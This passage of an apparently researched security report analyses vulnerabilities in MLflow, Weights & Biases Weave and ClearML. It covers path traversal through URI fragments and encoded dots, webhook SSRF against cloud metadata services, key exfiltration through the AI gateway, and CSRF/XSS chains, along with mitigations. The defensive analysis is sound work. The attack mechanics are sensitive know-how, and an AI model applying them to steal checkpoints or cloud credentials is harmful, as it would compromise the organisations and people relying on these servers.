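A second bypass followed on April 20, 2023. In remote artifact stores, a user could add the two dots to a model version's source and reach files outside MLflow's folder on the remote file server. This appears to be CVE-2023-2356. *BF Specification of CVE-2023-2356*, from the US standards agency NIST, traces that flaw to a missing check for relative paths in the function that validates the source. According to OSV's *GHSA-83fm-w79m-64r5* (2023), versions before 2.3.1 are vulnerable. Protect AI's article gave 2.2.3 as the version that fixed both bypasses, so a team that relied on it could have stopped upgrading too early. Corgea, a security company that lists MLflow's advisories, shows the flaw's severity as unknown.

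MLflow had another gap on Windows. The function that was supposed to reject full paths didn't recognize those that begin with a drive letter, such as `C:/temp`. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2023-3765* lists seven kinds of artifact request that relied on this function, and gives reading data, changing it and blocking access to it as possible results. MLflow fixed this in version 2.5.0.

### The December 2023 fixes

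MLflow 2.9.0 contained three security patches, and 2.9.2, the December patch release, contained six more. Four of the flaws fixed in 2.9.2 are described separately below because they had different effects and the 2024 flaws arose from the repairs.

CVE-2023-6909 let attackers read files, but accounts of its cause differ. Miggo's *CVE-2023-6909* attributes the flaw to MLflow checking the text before decoding it, which let encoded dots through. Later advisories describe the same CVE as a traversal through the URI's query string. MLflow's 2.9.2 release notes list a fix for each, one that decodes paths before checking them and one that disallows ".." in queries. The query explanation fits the later flaws better, since researchers described those as the same attack through another part of the URI.

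CVE-2023-6831 was a deletion flaw. Tenable's *CVE-2023-6831* (2023) gives it a score of 8.1, with high impact on integrity and availability and none on confidentiality. An attacker with a basic account could therefore use it to destroy a checkpoint but not to leak one.

CVE-2023-6975 was the most serious of the four, with a score of 9.8. Averlon's *CVE-2023-6975* reports that an attacker could use it to run commands on the server and access data and models. Ecosyste.ms' *MLFlow Path Traversal Vulnerability*, which appears to cover the same flaw, also lists 2.9.2 as the fixed version.

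CVE-2023-6753 is the least documented of these flaws. It probably corresponds to the release notes' entry about a path traversal on Windows, in the code that fetches datasets from web addresses. Version 2.9.0 had already patched an earlier flaw in that code. According to GitLab, MLflow took the file's name from the remote web server's reply and used it to build the path on the user's disk. A malicious server could therefore choose where the file was saved. If this match is right, CVE-2023-6753 was a greater danger to the computers of people loading datasets than to the tracking server.

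A closely related flaw, CVE-2023-6976, came from a small mistake. Miggo's *CVE-2023-6976* reports that MLflow's code called the function that checks a path and returns a cleaned version, but then used the user's original text. The patch assigned the function's result to the variable, so the code used the cleaned path. A reviewer who only looked for the check would have passed the vulnerable code.

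### Four flaws through the fragment

The patches in MLflow 2.9.2 covered the path and query of a URL. In 2024, researchers published several reports of attacks that instead used the fragment, the text after the hash sign.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-1483* (2024) describes an attack that uses a hash sign in place of a question mark in the locations of both an experiment and a model version. The flaw affected version 2.9.2 and let an attacker read any file on the server. GCVE's *CVE-2024-1594* (2024) covers the location that a user gives when creating an experiment, and lists a severity score of 7.5. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose entry GCVE reproduces, lists versions before 2.11.3 as affected. CVE-2024-3848 also involved the experiment's location, had the same score, and still worked in version 2.11.0. OSV's *GHSA-rfqq-wq6w-72jm* (2024) calls it a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-6909.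 According to Snyk's *Path Traversal Affecting mlflow package* (2024), versions 2.11.2 and 2.12.1 fix it, but 2.12.0 is vulnerable.

Each flaw worked the same way. Python's standard function for splitting a URI returns the fragment separately from the path and the query. MLflow's check examined other parts of the URI but not the fragment. When MLflow later converted the stored URI into a file path, it included the fragment.

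SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-3848* reproduces the maintainers' patch. A notice on the page says an AI wrote the surrounding text, but the patch is MLflow's code. The server now refuses to create an experiment if its location has any fragment, then checks the query as before. This is better than searching the fragment for two dots, because an artifact location doesn't need a fragment, but it still only adds one more part of the URI to the list of things to reject.

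OSV's *BIT-mlflow-2024-2928* (2024) is a fourth report of the same kind. It describes a failure to check URI fragments for `..` in version 2.9.2, fixed in 2.11.3. The four CVE numbers cover what was close to a single omission, so a count of MLflow's CVEs overstates the number of distinct flaws.

These records also show that automatic priorities can be unreliable. Many security teams use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. SentinelOne lists 77% for CVE-2024-3848, while GCVE showed 0.7% for CVE-2024-1594 in November 2026, although both flaws involve the same character in the same field of the same request. A team that patched only flaws above a threshold between those scores would have fixed the first and left the second.

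Researchers found other mismatches in the same months:

- In CVE-2024-1558, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-1558*, MLflow checked the decoded form of a model version's source and then stored the original form, which still contained the coded characters.
- In CVE-2024-3573, the function that decides whether an address is local, which harupy had corrected in 2023, got some addresses with an empty or `file` scheme wrong. OSV's *GHSA-hq88-wg7q-gp4g* (2024) gives this a score of 9.3.
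- In CVE-2024-1560, the deletion code decoded the path once more after the check. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1641* notes that this came after an attempt to fix a similar problem in CVE-2023-6831. An attacker with an account could delete whole folders.
- Another report, in GitLab's list, used a semicolon, which Python's function treats as the start of yet another separate part of the URI.

In MLflow 2.11.1, a user could register a second model whose name matched an existing one except for URL-encoded characters. According to GitLab, colleagues who asked for one model could get the other, so an attacker could substitute an altered model without touching any other file.

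### What the fixes left open

In March 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2024-8859* (2025) reported a file-read flaw in MLflow 2.15.1's code for DBFS, the Databricks file system. MLflow again checked only the path part of the address, not the query. The flaw affected only teams that used DBFS and had connected it to a local folder.

Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described a directory traversal flaw in model creation that let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. GitLab lists a similar flaw from 2026 in the code that handles artifact paths.

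CVE-2026-2614 had a different cause. MLflow's registry also stores prompts, the instructions that teams send to language models, and marks them with a tag. When a request to create a model version included this tag, the server skipped its check on the version's source and stored a path to a folder on its own disk. When someone later requested the version's files, the server returned them without checking that the version was actually a prompt. As with CVE-2023-1177 three years earlier, an attacker could point a model version at a folder of their choice and download from it. The attack required no login. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2614* gives a score of 7.5 and lists version 3.10.0 as the fix.

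A root-cause fix would make the decisive check when the server opens the file, not when it receives the address. The server would split and decode the address once, follow any symbolic links to find the real location on disk, and reject anything outside the folder the administrator has set aside for artifacts. It would no longer need a list of dangerous characters, because the way the address was written wouldn't matter. This check would also have stopped CVE-2026-2614, since a tag on the record can't change where a file is.

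The server would have to use the location it had checked, not the user's original text. CVE-2023-6976 and CVE-2024-1558 both came from breaking this rule. Every kind of request would also have to go through the same function, including file deletions and undocumented requests.

For remote storage, the equivalent is a list of permitted buckets and folders, like MLflow's optional pattern for model sources. Some teams deliberately keep artifacts in unusual places, such as a shared network drive, and making such limits compulsory would break their setups when they upgraded. MLflow's maintainers will sometimes accept that disruption, as they did in 2023 when they banned local model sources but let administrators opt out. That ban covered only one field of one request, though, and the 2024 flaws were in another field, the experiment's location.

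### Reading, writing and deleting

Anyone who wants to protect checkpoints has to separate these flaws by what the attacker can do with the file, although advisories group them all as path traversal.

| What the flaw allows | Examples | Effect on checkpoints | What the attacker also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a file exists | CVE-2023-1176 | None directly; confirms a guess about a path | A guess at the path |
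| Reading a file | CVE-2023-1177, CVE-2024-3848, CVE-2026-2614 | A copy of any checkpoint on the server's disk | The file's path, and a file that the server's account can read |
| Writing a file | CVE-2023-6975, CVE-2023-6976 | An altered or replaced checkpoint; possibly control of the server | Permission to write there, and often a later event that uses the file |
| Deleting files | CVE-2023-6831, CVE-2024-1560 | Lost checkpoints | An account, if the server has a login |

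Read access and write access differ most in how an attacker can use a file to take over the whole machine. An attacker with read access must find a file that contains something useful, such as a key, while one with write access can supply the contents. For an overwrite flaw in MLflow, Protect AI (2024) gives the examples of replacing the list of SSH keys, which control remote logins, and adding commands to a script that runs when a user next logs in. It describes running code this way as possible "with additional steps", and the second example depends on somebody logging in.

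An attacker with write access could also tamper with weights in place. Overwriting a checkpoint doesn't give the attacker a copy, but the team may deploy the altered version.

Deletion flaws are the least useful for theft, but an attacker who has already copied the weights could delete the originals, and a checkpoint from a long training run may be expensive to produce again. Before version 2.10.1, according to GitLab, any logged-in user with permission to edit one experiment could delete any artifact without path traversal.

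### Does reading files give complete control?

Protect AI wrote in its announcement of CVE-2023-1177 that attackers could "take complete system control". Dan McInerney, the Protect AI engineer who found the flaw, told a reporter that organizations using MLflow risked losing their models, an internal server and their Amazon cloud account.

Of the three, the loss of the models is the easiest to confirm. If the checkpoints are in MLflow's default local folder, the server's account must be able to read them to serve them. The attacker needs a checkpoint's full path, which is in the tracker's records. MLflow's default database is a file on the same disk, so an attacker who finds it gets the records of every run.

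CVE-2023-1177 also exposed checkpoints stored in a bucket instead of on the server's local disk. An attacker could choose a remote location, and the server would fetch the file with its own credential, so the attacker never had to see the key. On an open server, visitors could already download the listed models through the web page. The flaw also let attackers reach files the tracker didn't list, such as another group's models in a second bucket, unless the server's credential was limited to MLflow's own files.

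Whether an attacker can take control of the machine itself depends on what else is on the disk. Protect AI writes in its technical account, which is more careful than the announcement, that an attacker can gain the ability to run code "by grabbing the private SSH keys or cloud service provider credentials" from the server. The most valuable targets it names are the file where Amazon's tools store access keys, configuration files that contain database passwords, and the system's file of scrambled user passwords, which an attacker can try to crack. Ordinary user accounts can't read the password file on a normal Linux system, so an attacker can get it only if MLflow is running as the administrator.

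An engineer might start MLflow from a personal account on a shared machine, with an SSH key and a cloud access key in the home folder. The server runs as that engineer, so it can read both keys. An attacker who obtained them could use the SSH key to log in to any reachable machine that accepts it, possibly including this one, and the cloud key to access whatever the engineer is allowed to use. The claim is fair in this case, and it may even be an understatement for a group whose engineers have wide cloud permissions, since the attacker would not be limited to MLflow's machine.

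A second team runs MLflow in a container under a dedicated account and gives the machine a cloud role instead of a saved key. The container has no home folders or SSH keys. A file read there gives the attacker MLflow's settings, perhaps a database password, and any artifacts stored locally, but it doesn't by itself give complete control. The role's temporary credentials are normally not in a file on the disk, so the attacker would need a different flaw to get them.

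The official ratings reflect this uncertainty. CVE-2023-1177 got 9.8 because its scorers assumed high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVE-2024-1594 gives an attacker much the same ability to read files, but its scorers counted only the loss of confidentiality and gave it 7.5. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact of CVE-2024-1594 as "partial" rather than "total", the only other option. A score of 7.5 better describes the flaw itself, though 9.8 may be closer to what would happen on a badly configured server.

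An administrator can therefore limit much of the damage from the next flaw before anyone finds it. Running MLflow under a dedicated account with a narrow cloud role and no saved keys would have limited every file read in this section, but it would not have protected checkpoints in MLflow's own storage.

### Fifteen critical CVEs against two

JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) compared MLflow with Jenkins, a much older open-source program that many companies use to build and test software. Over two years, MLflow had 15 critical CVEs and Jenkins had two. JFrog attributed the difference to the immaturity of machine learning. By then, JFrog's researchers had reported 22 flaws in 15 machine-learning projects, including a path traversal flaw in Weave, a W&B tool that a later section covers.

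Another explanation is that more people were being paid to look for flaws. Protect AI ran huntr, a bug bounty program for open-source AI software that had more than 13,000 members by January 2024. Bounty hunters tend to follow one another. Protect AI wrote in June 2023 that after it had drawn attention to one area of MLflow's code, "other curious minds began looking there as well." The two bypasses of the first fix followed within a month. MLflow was also a conspicuous target. Over the same period, Protect AI's count of publicly reachable MLflow servers rose from 867 to more than 1,000, and Ecosyste.ms has since recorded more than 20 million downloads of the package in a month.

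Huntr can also raise the count, because it assigns CVE numbers itself, as it did for CVE-2024-1594, and can give similar reports separate numbers. The fragment flaws alone produced four CVEs. JFrog counted only critical flaws, so severity ratings also affect its total. Protect AI's January 2024 report listed eight vulnerabilities that MLflow had fixed by version 2.9.2 and rated six of them critical, four with the maximum score of 10. If JFrog counted those six, two fifths of its total came from one monthly report by a bounty program. JFrog didn't publish the list behind either number, so it's unclear whether it included them.

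A bounty program can only pay for flaws that exist. Comparing MLflow with Jenkins partly measures age, because Jenkins has been in use for far longer and researchers have had more time to remove its simplest mistakes. The sequence of fixes is stronger evidence about MLflow's code. The maintainers patched the same few functions again and again, usually within days or weeks of a report, and researchers got past the patches by changing a character or using the next part of the URI. This is a weakness regardless of the number of CVEs. On this reading, Protect AI and JFrog were both right, because the code handled addresses in an unusually fragile way and the bounty program exposed this quickly. A tracker with fewer CVEs is not necessarily safer if nobody has been paid to examine it.

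The number of MLflow advisories has kept growing, and Corgea's list had reached 100 by mid-2026. That total covers every kind of flaw, and the round number may mean the list is capped at 100.

*Cycode's AI Scanner Found 38 Bugs in MLflow* (Smith, September 2026) describes a test by Cycode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Its scanner uses a language model to trace how data moves through a program. The scanner produced 87 possible findings in MLflow's code, and Cycode published 38 after removing duplicates and checking for root causes.

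The 38 findings were not necessarily new vulnerabilities in September 2026, and some may be flaws that MLflow's maintainers had fixed long before. Cycode's announcement, *Introducing Agentic Code Scanning*, explains that the company ran the scanner on ten code repositories. Six of them, including MLflow's, were frozen at a version with a published CVE, which for MLflow was a known file-read flaw. The announcement lists that CVE as the one validated finding for MLflow and doesn't mention the 38. The larger figure comes from Ronen Slavin, Cycode's chief technology officer, who answered Smith's questions in writing and called the published benchmark "an existence proof, not a rate."

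The test is more informative about why such flaws last. Cycode's ordinary rule-based scanner also detected MLflow's file-read flaw, but the rule that caught it raised 573 alarms, only two of them in the right file. A volunteer maintainer is unlikely to read them all. Two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, found none of the four injection and traversal flaws in the test. Cycode chose the test and sells the product that did best, so the comparison with its rivals deserves some doubt. The alarm count is more credible because it reflects poorly on Cycode's own rules.

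Slavin named three of the additional findings: a template injection, an archive-extraction flaw of a type covered in a later section, and a traversal through symbolic links in the artifact store. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file or folder. The link's own path can lie inside the permitted folder and contain no dots, hash signs or encoded characters, so none of the checks on the text of an address would catch it.

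## Request forgery and stolen cloud credentials in MLflow

Software on a cloud server gets temporary credentials for the server's role by sending a request to the metadata service, so a flaw that only lets an attacker read files doesn't normally expose them. If an attacker can make MLflow send that request and show the reply, the attacker gets the server's cloud access, which often includes the bucket with the team's checkpoints. In August 2026, attackers began trying this on MLflow servers within hours of a CVE being published.

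### How a forged request reaches the metadata service

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. Many programs fetch addresses that users give them, such as a chat program that downloads a linked page to show a preview. If the program accepts any address, a user can link to an internal payroll page, and the request will come from one of the company's own machines. A firewall that keeps outsiders away from the payroll page won't block it.

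On a cloud machine, the most valuable internal address is usually that of the metadata service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use the same numeric address for it, and other computers can't reach it directly. Amazon designed the first version of its service on the assumption that any program on the machine may have the machine's credentials, so a request needs no password. The reply contains a key identifier, a secret, a session token and an expiry time. Anyone who has these values can normally use them from any computer until they expire, and the attacker can get new ones the same way until the flaw is fixed.

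In 2019, an attacker used this method to get a role's credentials from a server at the US bank Capital One, then copied the records of more than 100 million people from the bank's S3 buckets.

An MLflow tracking server in the cloud is a good target for the same attack. Some of its ordinary features send requests to addresses that users supply, and by default it doesn't require a login. Under proxied access, its service identity must be able to read the whole artifact store, so an attacker who steals that identity's credential can download checkpoints directly from the bucket. These downloads bypass MLflow's permissions for experiments and models and don't appear in its web log.

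### A missing check, then an incomplete one

A webhook is a message that a program sends to a web address when a particular event occurs. MLflow's model registry can send one when someone registers a new model version, to notify a chat channel or deployment system. The user who sets up the webhook supplies the address.

Early versions of MLflow's webhook feature stored any address without checking it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes how an attacker could therefore force the server to send requests to internal services, cloud metadata addresses or any outside server. MLflow sent these as POST requests, the type of web request that programs use to submit data.

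The published scores for this flaw understated its danger. Exploit Intel's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.1, which assumes that the attacker has an account, but a server with MLflow's default settings doesn't require one. The page also lists an EPSS estimate of 0.03%, so a team that prioritized patches by predicted exploitation would have put the flaw near the bottom of its list. Three months after the flaw's publication in May 2026, attackers were exploiting a closely related flaw in the same feature.

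The records also differ on which version fixed the flaw. The description of CVE-2026-2393 lists versions before 3.9.0 as affected, but one of the two version ranges on Exploit Intel runs up to 3.10.0. According to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, MLflow added its protection against forged requests in 3.10.0, so an administrator who upgraded only to 3.9.0 may not have had that protection.

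The check in 3.10.0 examined the address the user entered, and attackers could bypass it in two ways. MITRE's CVE record, *MLflow* (2026), covers both under CVE-2026-64849.

One way around the check was a redirect, a reply in which a web server tells the sender to try another address. An attacker could enter the address of a public server, which passed the check, and have that server redirect MLflow to an internal address. The delivery code followed the redirect without checking the new address.

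The other way used the lookup that turns a host name into a numeric address. MLflow looked up the name during the check and approved the public address it received, but the delivery code looked up the name again before connecting. Whoever owns a domain controls the answers to these lookups, so an attacker could return a public address for the check and an internal one a moment later. This technique, called DNS rebinding, was also used in the attack on MLflow through a visitor's browser.

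As in many of the path traversal flaws, MLflow checked one form of an address and used another. The delivery code should have connected to the numeric address that had passed the check, and it should have either refused redirects or checked every new address as strictly as the original. MLflow fixed both gaps in version 3.15.0.

### Why returning the reply made it worse

Many SSRF flaws are blind, meaning the attacker can make the server send a request but can't see the response. A blind request to the metadata service may return credentials to the server, but the attacker never receives them. The attacker can still do harm with requests that change something, or learn a little from response times.

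MLflow lets users test a webhook to confirm that its address works. The test showed the user the status code and full text of the reply, which is useful when a chat service rejects a message. If an attacker entered an internal address, the test showed them the contents of the internal page. Hive Pro's *MLflow SSRF Flaw (CVE-2026-64849) Hands Attackers Your Cloud Credentials* distinguishes this from a typical forged request, which does not let the attacker read data. The readable pages could include administrator pages that accept any visitor from the same machine, as well as other internal services.

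Returning the reply was probably the more serious of the two design mistakes. If the test function had reported only whether the message arrived, attackers could still have used the redirect and the second lookup to send requests inside the network, but the metadata service's response would have stayed on the server. Users would have lost little, since a status code is enough to diagnose most broken webhooks.

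CVE-2026-64849 has a score of 9.3. Its damage ratings match those of CVE-2026-2393, with a high loss of confidentiality, slight harm to integrity and none to availability. It scores higher because its scorers assumed that the attacker needs no account and that the harm spreads beyond MLflow to other systems. Those assumptions fit an open server in the cloud better than a server with a login, and the record's wording changed after publication to reflect this. According to Rapid7 (2026), a security company that reproduces the later wording, the flaw affects versions from 3.3.0 up to but not including 3.15.0, and an attacker needs valid credentials if MLflow's login is turned on.

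The login therefore kept strangers out if the team had changed the default password, but it protected less against people inside the organization. Rapid7 describes no requirement beyond a valid login, so a user without permission to open any model could apparently have obtained the credential that gives access to all of them.

### The attacks of August 2026

The flaw became public on August 2 but did not get a CVE number until August 17, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026). During those 15 days, security tools that search by CVE number would not have found it.

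SecurityWeek reported that the security company watchTowr saw attacks within hours of the CVE's assignment. Two days later, on August 19, CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and urged federal agencies to patch it within two weeks. CISA also judged that the attack could be automated, which helps explain the speed, since a script can try the same request on every server listed by a search engine such as Shodan. Rapid7 dates its entry for the flaw August 25, so a team that waited for that entry would have started work more than a week after the attacks began.

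The evidence about what attackers took is weaker than the headlines suggest. Yordan Ganchev, a threat intelligence specialist at watchTowr, told Cyber Daily that the company's evidence came from honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do. He described attackers targeting MLflow systems in the cloud "in an attempt to extract credentials and secrets" from well-known internal addresses. Honeypots are good evidence of what attackers want and how soon they start, but they can't show how many real servers attackers got into, because they record only attacks on themselves.

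SecurityWeek quoted a stronger statement from watchTowr, that attackers were using the flaw to "exfiltrate cloud credentials and secrets". Both statements may rest on the same honeypot data, so the more careful one is safer to rely on.

The security company Rescana goes further in *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft*, reporting that in several incidents it describes as confirmed, attackers stole cloud credentials and used them to list the victims' cloud resources, mine cryptocurrency, or create new accounts and roles so that they could return later. It names no victims. The account is plausible, since attackers commonly make money from stolen cloud access by mining cryptocurrency, but it comes from a single vendor and deserves caution until a victim or an investigator confirms it.

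None of these accounts reports a stolen model, but that is only weak evidence that nobody took one. A decoy has no valuable checkpoints to steal, and a real victim might not notice a copy, especially with S3's logging of file reads turned off. The large bill from cryptocurrency mining soon gives the owner a reason to investigate, but copying a checkpoint may never do so. Still, the behavior Rescana describes is that of attackers who wanted any cloud account they could get, and many of them may not have known or cared that the server belonged to a machine-learning team.

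Nobody in these accounts says how many servers were open to attack. SecurityWeek mentions more than 60 million monthly downloads of MLflow, but most are presumably client library installations on laptops and automated build machines, and the flaw is in the server. Robbie Mueller, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, also warned in Cyber Daily against estimating exposure from downloads, and added that affected organizations are hard to count when their inventories don't list these systems accurately or show which ones are reachable from the internet.

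Upgrading to 3.15.0 closes the flaw but doesn't cancel any credentials already stolen from a server that was open to the internet in August 2026. On AWS, an administrator can revoke the role's current sessions instead of waiting for them to expire. watchTowr advised reviewing audit logs and checking whether credentials might have leaked. Calls to the webhook test function in MLflow's web log are worth checking, especially if the team doesn't use webhooks. Any new users or roles in the cloud account matter more than the stolen credentials, because they keep working after the stolen credentials expire.

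### Would a stricter metadata service have stopped them?

Amazon released a second version of its metadata service in late 2019, a few months after the Capital One theft. Under this version, a program must first get a session token by sending a PUT request, a less common type of web request. It must then include that token in a header, a labelled line in the request, each time it asks for credentials. The token is valid for at most six hours and works only on the machine that requested it.

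Software running on the machine can easily carry out these steps, but they are hard for an attacker who can only choose an address, because an address can't contain a header or set the request type. Google and Microsoft use a simpler version of this defense, rejecting requests that lack a particular fixed header. The header's value is public, but the check works because a program tricked into visiting an address won't add the header by accident.

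MLflow's webhooks send POST requests. A redirect can turn a POST request into a GET request but not into a PUT request, and it can't add a header. According to the published descriptions of CVE-2026-64849, the attacker controls the request's destination but not its headers. The table shows how these limits apply to each service.

| Metadata service | What a request for credentials needs | Could a forged MLflow webhook get the credentials? |
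|---|---|---|
| Amazon, version 1 | The right address | Yes |
| Amazon, version 2 | A session token from an earlier PUT request, in a header | No |
| Google Cloud | A fixed header | Apparently not |
| Microsoft Azure | A fixed header | Apparently not |

Hive Pro's claim that the flaw exposes credentials on Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds alike looks too broad. Rescana reports that attackers tried the metadata addresses of all three, which is likely, since trying takes little effort. But attempts on Google or Microsoft should have failed unless the attacker could add the required header. If Rescana's incidents happened as described, the most likely victims are machines on Amazon's cloud that still accepted version 1 of the metadata service.

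Many machines may still accept version 1 of Amazon's instance metadata service. A machine can accept both versions at once, and version 2 then gives no protection against forged requests, because the attacker can use version 1. To prevent this, an administrator has to set the machine to require version 2. Amazon has made that setting the default for machine types released since mid-2024, but older types can still accept version 1, and a machine set up in 2021 and never changed probably does.

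Requiring version 2 can break old software that supports only version 1, which is the main reason to leave both on. The risk is small for a machine that runs only a recent MLflow server, because current versions of Amazon's software libraries use version 2 by default.

By default, the reply that carries the session token can travel only one network step, so a program in a container on a separate internal network often can't receive it. Administrators therefore raise the limit to two steps when MLflow in a container needs the role. The higher limit doesn't help an attacker with a forged webhook, who still can't send the PUT request. On ECS, Amazon's container service, software gets its credentials from another address that doesn't use session tokens, so the version 2 setting doesn't cover it. That address includes a random identifier, which an attacker would first have to learn.

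A strict metadata service doesn't protect the other internal pages that a forged request can reach. It also doesn't stop an attacker who can run code on the server, because that code can request a session token as easily as MLflow can. The fix in 3.15.0 is therefore still necessary, but a team on Amazon's cloud that had required version 2 of the metadata service before August 2026 would have kept its role's credentials safe from this particular attack, even without knowing about the flaw.

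### Secrets in the server's environment

Some administrators give their MLflow server an access key instead of a role. They store the key in environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts. A different flaw, CVE-2026-4035, exposed these keys, and no setting of the metadata service would have prevented it.

The flaw was in MLflow's AI gateway. To connect the gateway to a model provider, a user enters the provider's key and the web address where the gateway should send requests. MLflow also accepted the name of an environment variable in place of the key, and the server filled in the variable's value when it sent a request. This common convenience keeps the key out of the saved settings.

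According to Rapid7, the server looked up whatever variable the user named and sent its value to whatever address the user had entered. A user could name the variable that holds the server's S3 secret, enter their own computer's address, and receive the secret as if it were a login for a model provider. Amazon publicly documents the standard names of these variables, so an attacker wouldn't have to guess them. Other secrets that an administrator passes to the server as variables, such as a database password, would have been just as exposed.

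Any user with low privileges could carry out this attack when MLflow's login was on, and with the default settings anyone who could reach the server could. Rapid7 lists two severity scores, 7.7 and 9.1. Both assume an attacker with an account, but the higher one also counts some damage to integrity and availability. Rapid7's description supports counting at least the damage to integrity, because an attacker with a stolen key that allows writing could replace checkpoints, and the replacements might then run the attacker's code on colleagues' machines.

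In the webhook attacks, the attacker wanted the reply from an internal address, whereas here the attacker wanted the request itself, which went to a public address, as a request to a real model provider would. A check that rejects internal addresses would have allowed it. An administrator could have limited the damage with a firewall rule that lets the server connect only to approved outside addresses, though the rule would have to allow every model provider the team uses.

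MLflow fixed the flaw in version 3.11.0, but someone who has already stolen an access key can keep reading the bucket until the key's owner revokes it. A team that ran the gateway on an earlier version, with keys in the server's environment and users it didn't fully trust, should replace all those keys. The team can avoid storing such keys by giving the server a role instead, but on Amazon's cloud it should then require version 2 of the metadata service from the start.

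## Stolen keys and roles in ClearML, Weights & Biases and ZenML

The MLflow flaws of 2026 exposed the server's credentials. An attacker can often reach the same checkpoints with a user's login, because a tracker sends files to anyone who presents a valid one. In 2024, security researchers showed how an attacker could reach other people's models on W&B, ClearML and ZenML with a low-privilege account, or with no account if they could get a user to click a link.

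### Readable API keys on a Weights & Biases server

A training job can't log in through a web page, so it sends an API key, a long random string, with its requests. The W&B server treats anyone who sends the key as the key's owner.

Weave, W&B's toolkit for tracking and evaluating applications built on language models, can run as part of W&B Server, which customers can host themselves. One Weave function sends files from an artifact folder to logged-in users. JFrog found that a user with few privileges could make this function send any file on the server (CVE-2024-7340).

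Weave's developers had expected such requests and wrote in a code comment that the function should refuse any path outside the artifact folder. The function checked whether the artifact folder was among the folders above the requested file, but it used the path exactly as the user had written it. On the photo site from the section on path traversal, a visitor could ask for `/srv/photos/../notes.txt`. A check like Weave's would approve this path because it contains `/srv/photos`, and the operating system would then follow the two dots and open `/srv/notes.txt`. Working out the file's real location before the check would have prevented this.

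Weave then passed the path to a standard function that refuses files outside a given folder. This check didn't catch the mistake because Weave's code set that folder to the root of the disk, which contains every file.

JFrog's researchers used the flaw to read the file where MySQL, the server's database, stored users' API keys in plain text. If an administrator had an active key, an ordinary user could copy it and become an administrator.

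A server can store a hash of each key instead of the key itself. A hash is a scrambled version that nobody can practically turn back into the key, and the server checks a login by hashing the key it receives and comparing the two. Someone who read the table would then get nothing that works as a login. The attack also depends on MySQL keeping its files where Weave can read them. A company with its database on a separate machine would probably have kept the keys out of reach, but not the other files on the W&B machine.

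JFrog warned that an attacker with administrator rights could plant malicious code in the models in W&B's registry. Copying the models should be at least as easy, because the server would sign download links for the attacker as it does for the real administrator. The attacker would not need the bucket's credential, and the logs would show the administrator's name.

W&B fixed the file-read vulnerability with Weave 0.50.8. Upgrading doesn't cancel keys that someone already copied, so a team that ran an older version with users it didn't fully trust should also replace its keys, starting with the administrators'.

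### How a web page could act as a ClearML user

An attacker could begin an attack on ClearML without a login by using cross-site request forgery (CSRF). When someone logs in to a website, the browser saves a cookie and may attach it to later requests to that site, even requests started by a page on another site. In a CSRF attack, the attacker builds a page that makes a visitor's browser send requests to a site where the visitor is logged in. Websites usually prevent this by requiring a secret value that other sites can't read, or by telling the browser not to attach the cookie to requests from other sites.

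HiddenLayer found no protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF) anywhere in ClearML's API server. If a logged-in user opened an attacker's web page, the page could change that user's data and settings, or add the attacker to the user's projects and workspaces (areas where teams keep their projects).

Browsers normally don't let the attacker's page read the reply to a forged request, so the page couldn't download a model. Joining the workspace gets around this because the attacker can then log in and view its contents.

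As in the browser attacks on MLflow, the attacker's page can also act on servers inside the company's network. GCVE's *CVE-2024-24593* (2024) warns of attacks on ClearML installations "within closed off networks". A firewall therefore offers little protection against this flaw if employees can open outside web pages and the attacker knows or guesses the server's address.

HiddenLayer scored the flaw 9.6. NVD scored it 8.8 because it didn't count harm to systems beyond ClearML. When CISA assessed the flaw in June 2025, it recorded no known exploitation. It also judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack, presumably because a person has to open the page. ClearML fixed the flaw in server version 1.14.2.

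The other flaw HiddenLayer found in the web page, CVE-2024-24594, required an attacker to already be able to add results to a project. ClearML has a tab for debug samples, such as images from a run, and users can give an image's web address instead of uploading it. If the address ended in `.html`, ClearML fetched the page, marked it as safe and displayed it. Any script in that page then ran in the browser of everyone who opened the tab, an attack called cross-site scripting (XSS).

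### From one click to a whole ClearML server

HiddenLayer combined the two flaws. On its own, a forged request affects only people who visit the attacker's page, and a harmful sample affects only people who share a project with the attacker.

ClearML's file server had no login at the time, but the researchers needed the random task identifiers in the file paths to reach another team's files. To get them, they built a page that made a logged-in visitor's browser invite the researchers' account to the visitor's workspace. As bait, they suggested a blog post with advice on ClearML, which would mostly attract its users.

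Once in the workspace, an attacker can see its projects, datasets and tasks, and their identifiers. The attacker can then add a debug sample whose script sends the same invitation from the browser of each colleague who opens it, which gives access to those colleagues' other workspaces. Only one person has to fall for an outside link, because the others only need to open new results in a project they trust.

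Finally, HiddenLayer uploaded a doctored file that ran code on the computer of anyone who loaded it. The next section covers this type of attack.

The number of checkpoints the attacker gets depends on where the team keeps them. A workspace member can download models stored on ClearML's own file server. For a checkpoint in a cloud bucket, the model's record contains only the address, and the attacker still needs a storage key. If the team uses buckets, the attacker would at this stage have its metrics, settings and file locations, but not its weights. The attacker could get the key through the doctored file, because researchers' machines often store it in `clearml.conf`.

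### Plaintext passwords and ClearML's fixes

The fourth server flaw that HiddenLayer reported, CVE-2024-24595, is that ClearML's open-source server stored passwords unencrypted in a MongoDB database that had no access control of its own. By default, other computers can't reach that database, so an attacker would first have to break into the machine it runs on.

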